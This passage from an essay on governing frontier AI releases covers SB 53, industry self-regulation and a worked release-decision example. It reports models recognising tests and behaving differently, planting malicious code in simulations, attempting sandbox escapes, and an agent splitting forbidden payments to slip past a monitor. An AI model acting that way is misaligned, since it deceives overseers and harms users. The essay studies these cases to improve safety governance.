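California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves more to the companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law does not specify which officer must approve a release. A company could comply by giving the whole decision to its chief executive, as long as it disclosed that arrangement and followed it. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that its choices will affect how other governments regulate AI.

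SB 53 is stronger on warnings. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, provided their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, update them monthly on any investigation, and tell directors and officers about the reports at least every quarter. Such rules might have made it harder for OceanGate to keep its directors ignorant of David Lochridge's complaint. However, the protection may not cover an engineer who notices something alarming while working on an ordinary product. A quarterly report would also be too slow to inform a decision about a launch planned for the following week.

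In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors partly as a way to meet its commitments under it. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would mainly risk embarrassment.

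Nothing in the EU Code, SB 53 or the reported terms of the accord requires the people who decide on a release to have trained, tested or monitored an AI model. The EU Code comes closest, since it calls for companies to give those responsible for managing risk enough resources and access to knowledge. The FAA sets much stricter requirements for an airline's director of operations, whereas a frontier AI company may appoint anyone to the equivalent job. Several companies have chosen people with long research careers, probably because those people founded the companies or rose through them, but their successors may have quite different backgrounds.

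## Could these arrangements work in AI companies?

While he worked at OpenAI, David Robinson never knowingly met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported this in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, citing the essay he published in The Atlantic in October 2026, after he resigned. OpenAI is too large for him to have known everyone, but he oversaw its safety reports and would probably have met such people if they had much say in its launches.

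Robinson wants AI companies to learn from those industries. How much they need to learn depends partly on what their own staff already know.

### Who has operational experience of AI?

Researchers who run training know a model from its earliest stages. They learn what a failing run looks like, and they soon find out whether a change has helped. But most of that feedback shows whether the model is getting better at its tasks. If the model later harms users, the researchers may have moved on to the next one by the time anyone finds out.

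People who test models have seen much more bad behaviour, because they look for it. However, a model may recognise a test. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's warning that models are getting better at this and might behave differently in real use. A reactor, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1 real task out of 100, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It would overstep about once in 1,000 tests, instead of ten times. A tester who simply counted failures would underestimate how often the model oversteps in real use by a factor of ten, however many models they had tested before.

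A model might also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked a software supply chain without being asked to. According to 华尔街见闻, it planted malicious code in 29.2% of runs and often noted in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same on a real network. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, concluded that good behaviour could not show whether the model was aligned, because it was so aware of evaluations and the time for testing was so short.

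Engineers who respond to incidents have the job most like a reactor operator's. They watch systems in use, decide whether an alarm is real and shut things down. They also get far more practice than reactor operators. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape from sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model). But the engineers learn only from incidents that someone detects, and they may not know why a model misbehaved or how the next model will behave.

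Someone who has run shifts at a reactor or an airport would know how people behave around a hazard that has not hurt anyone lately, even if they knew nothing about AI models. They may have watched a crew get used to an alarm, or start ticking off a checklist without thinking about it. They would also know how much time routine safety work takes, which people who have only worked at start-ups may badly underestimate.

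AI companies may also need people who know the places where their models will be used. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated how ill Black patients were. Someone who had worked in a clinic serving poor patients might have spotted this mistake, which even an experienced model developer could easily have missed.

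### Robinson's case for learning from other industries

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson thinks this worked well for chatbots. But a company that finds faults by letting them occur will sometimes have failures. He argues that these get bigger as the systems become more powerful, and eventually one could be too big to correct.

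He cites Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings and once led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. When he joined, he wrote that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano brings experience of doing the technical work himself to the committee, but he has not run a reactor or an airport either.

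Robinson proposes layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In an interview with National Public Radio (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), he gave the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards catch the mistake and keep the passengers safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson says AI companies do not know how to build such a system, "but other people do".

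Layered safeguards work well against a tired mechanic's mistakes because he is not trying to get past them. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if a model good at hacking can find one way past all three once in 1,000 attempts, the overall risk is about a thousand times higher, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind may hardly reduce it.

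Robinson acknowledged this problem to NPR, saying that a model might become better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in, and that it would then have to want to do the right thing. He therefore also recommends that, before building much more capable systems, companies develop new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. People from nuclear plants and airports could help with the redundancy, but they have never had to determine a machine's goals.

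OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The company also told reporters that it was tightening security on its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These steps are useful, and its pauses in 2026 support its claim about slowing down. But the four outside organisations it has named all specialise in AI, so they do not supply the experience that Robinson found missing.

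Other people from OpenAI disagreed about how far he was right. Joshua Achiam, who worked there for almost nine years, agreed that safety practices good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. The commentator known as roon called iterative deployment a great success. It probably was for faults that OpenAI could quickly correct, like GPT-4o's flattery, but it would be a poor way to learn whether a model can take over a power grid.

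Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also does research at OpenAI, said that AI has come as far in a few years as aviation did between the Wright brothers and carrying billions of people. Aviation learned its safety lessons from deadly accidents, but it developed slowly enough to learn them, and AI is moving too fast to do the same. That could be a reason for AI companies to borrow aviation's lessons, but it also limits what they can borrow. An AI company could start next week to teach its senior staff to accept challenges from junior staff, as airlines do. But airlines' knowledge of how metal cracks would not help it, and the equivalent knowledge about AI models mostly does not exist yet.

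### Is AI too new for old safety methods?

These ideas predate the recent incidents. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that when AI is put to high-risk uses, the people and AI systems must together work as a high-reliability organisation. Raymond Arnold suggested on the forum LessWrong in 2022 that AI companies should learn from the research on such organisations. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside proposed in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a chief risk officer take part in decisions about training and releasing models.

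Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that people are often wrong to treat AI as an entirely new technology that needs its own theory of safety. In their view, safety depends on how a whole system works, including its staff, incentives and computers, and an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. They therefore think AI companies rely too much on improving and testing the model itself. They doubt that a high score on common measures of model performance, such as the AUC in their title, can show that a system is safe.

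They recommend senior safety posts, records that show who decided what, and serious self-criticism after near misses. They also want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who look for faults in everything. Such rewards would make it easier for someone like Boisjoly at Thiokol to speak up, but managers would still need a way to tell which objections are serious.

Kroll and colleagues are right about much of the recent trouble. Someone on duty at OpenAI should have been able to stop the training run of 20 September sooner, and it takes no theory of artificial minds to see that. But they also reject the idea of risk from AI itself and think it distracts from risks in particular real systems. This makes their advice less useful for Robinson's worst case, in which the model has its own aims and works against the people controlling it. Even an organisation that is excellent at running industrial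 equipment would have had no practice with a system that hides its faults.

### An industry body like the nuclear one

Robinson thinks the push for safety has to come from outside the companies, partly because their staff are too busy with the next launch to consider major changes. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj asks whether the companies could act together. He calls them hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel forced to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may take that as permission. He says the nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself.

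The obvious model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island. It sends people from other plants to assess how each plant is run. They know the work but don't have to explain a delay to the managers of the plant they are assessing. Similar assessments would help AI companies a great deal, because the people who know most about a model are usually the ones who built it and want to release it.

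AI companies would find it harder to share their staff in this way. Most American nuclear companies were selling electricity in separate areas when they set up INPO, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and have valuable secrets. An engineer who found a fault at a rival company might delay its launch. Two companies could also tacitly agree to assess each other leniently. A shared body could avoid some of this by employing its own assessors, or by hiring engineers who had left a company a year before, but these people would know less about the latest models.

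Some people would rather rely on the courts. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, opposes Dario Amodei's proposal to slow development. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he says unsafe laboratories should shut down and points to the civil and criminal penalties they might face. Penalties would give companies a reason to be careful while leaving them to decide how. But a company that could pay at most $1 trillion has no more financial reason to avoid causing $5 trillion of damage than to avoid causing $1 trillion. Nvidia would also lose sales if its customers slowed down.

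### What might not carry over

Chemical plant operators can shut down at a fixed pressure because engineers know roughly how much the vessel can withstand. There is no comparable figure for how much deception or persistence in a model is too much. OpenAI's thresholds depend on judgement, and its goal of producing safety cases as rigorous as aviation's implies that it cannot yet do so. Without agreed limits, an examiner would struggle to judge whether someone should be licensed to approve releases.

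Companies can still set limits on everything around the model. They could require a training run to stop if the model reaches the internet, or if nobody answers an alert within ten minutes. Staff can tell whether these rules have been broken without understanding the model's reasoning, but a model can still be unsafe to release even if every rule has been followed.

Experience with particular models also goes out of date quickly. Suppose half of what an engineer knows about one model's habits applies to the next, and a new model arrives every six months. After two years away from the work, only a sixteenth of that knowledge would still apply, so it would make little sense to copy the FAA's requirement of three years as a captain. The nuclear licence is a better guide, because it applies to one plant and lapses if the holder stops working shifts. A company could require people to spend 100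 hours monitoring a new model in internal use before they help decide on its release. Knowledge of how staff behave under pressure should last much longer, which is one reason to hire people from older industries.

AI companies may have enough failures to learn from. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Opus 5.5, tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, so 2,000 runs would give staff about 30 attempts to study. They could replay these in drills, and trainees would find out at once whether they had made the right decision. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, this could produce real expertise in recognising common kinds of misbehaviour. The drills would not prepare anyone for a kind that has never happened, and they might make staff overconfident if the sandbox had stopped every attempt they studied.

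New safety routines can also become symbolic. Kroll and colleagues warn that risk management tasks are sometimes carried out for their own sake, without reducing any risk, and they think this is already true of much auditing and documentation of AI models. OceanGate's director of safety position seems to have existed only on paper. A company could test a review by slipping a false test result into one file in twenty and counting how often reviewers notice. If they miss eight out of ten, the company is spending a lot of time on a review that catches little, and it should change or drop the review.

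The people who know a model best may be biased in its favour. Researchers who have spent a year on it will want it to succeed, and they may own shares in the company. This is a good reason not to let them approve a release alone, but leaving them out would lose information that nobody else has. It seems better to require them to give evidence and let someone with less at stake decide.

### One release decision under three designs

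Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent on Thursday that will handle emails and payments for small businesses. In 4,000 simulated tasks, it did something the user had not authorised four times, or once in 1,000 tasks. An automatic monitor is supposed to block nine out of ten such actions. The company expects a million tasks a day, so the number of unauthorised actions that get through should be

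1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100 a day.

The company's limit is 200, so the agent passes. But employees have been trying the agent for a month, and three times it split a forbidden payment into smaller ones that the monitor let through. The monitor was designed to check payments one at a time. If it really blocks only half of all unauthorised actions, 500 a day will get through. Delaying the release by two weeks would cost $30 million.

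The test may also have underestimated the rate of unauthorised actions. If the true rate were twice as high, 4,000 tasks would still produce four or fewer about one time in ten. At that rate, 200 unauthorised actions a day would get through even if the monitor worked as well as the company claims.

The company could give the decision to an experienced operator, an independent technical authority or several people who must all agree.

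| Design | Who qualifies | What they see | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's veto | An engineer who has monitored this agent for 100 hours, passed drills on past incidents and did not help to train it | Alerts, full records of what the agent did, and the test report | The board's safety committee, after hearing the engineer |
| Independent technical authority | Engineers outside research and product development who know testing, security and statistics | The safety case, the data behind it and any request to waive a limit | The board's safety committee, which must record its reasons |
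| Joint sign-off | The head of training, the head of incident response and the executive in charge of the product | The test report and whatever each one's department knows | Nobody directly, but the chief executive could replace one of them |

An engineer with a veto would probably block this release, because she has seen the three split payments and knows the monitor will miss nearly all others like them. But she might not notice a danger that never comes up when employees use the agent, such as how well it helps criminals write fraudulent emails. Her colleagues might then take her silence as proof that the agent was safe. Kroll and colleagues worry that giving front-line developers and users the job of controlling risks lets others escape responsibility for those risks. If the release went badly, executives could say the engineer had been free to stop it. She would also have to keep working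 with the people whose launch she delayed, so the company would need to protect her from dismissal.

The independent technical authority would start with the safety case and might ask how the company knows that the monitor blocks nine out of ten unauthorised actions. If the company had tested the monitor only on the previous agent, the authority would refuse to approve the release until someone tested it on the new one. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX, according to Kroll and colleagues, when it told regulators that a system's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it would be safe in the airliner.

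But the authority might never hear about the split payments if the incident team recorded them as minor and nobody put them in the safety case. Testers could then repeat the same kinds of task as before and find that the monitor still blocked nine out of ten unauthorised actions, and the authority would approve the release. The authority might also defend a bad standard. The limit of 200 a day treats a wrongly deleted email and a stolen payment as equally serious, and engineers who judge every agent against that limit may stop asking whether it makes sense.

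Joint sign-off brings the most knowledge to the decision, provided people share it. The head of incident response could mention the payments, and the head of training could explain why the agent learned to split them. But the head of training might also say that last night's version has fixed the problem. With the launch two days away, the other two may believe this without anyone testing it, and each may assume that someone else has checked the monitor. To make that less likely, all three could write down, before they meet, what percentage of unauthorised actions they think the monitor blocks. If two write 90% and the head of incident response writes 50%, they know to discuss why their estimates differ.

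For this release, the technical authority seems the best choice to make the final decision, as long as the engineer can send it evidence directly and hold the launch for a few days while it investigates. The engineer knows what the agent did, and the authority is better able to find out how often the agent might do it again. The authority could also more easily resist the product executive, who has no control over its budget.

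The company could reduce the harm from a mistake by first releasing the agent to 1% of users. With 10,000 tasks a day, about one unauthorised action a day would get past the monitor if it blocks 90% of them, and about five if it blocks 50%. After ten days the total would be roughly 10 or 50, so the company should be able to tell which figure is closer to the truth by checking the records carefully. The engineer on duty should be able to withdraw the agent without asking anyone. This is still iterative deployment, but the company can refund a wrong payment. It would be a much worse way to test a model that might copy itself onto other computers, because withdrawing it from 1% of users might not remove the copies.
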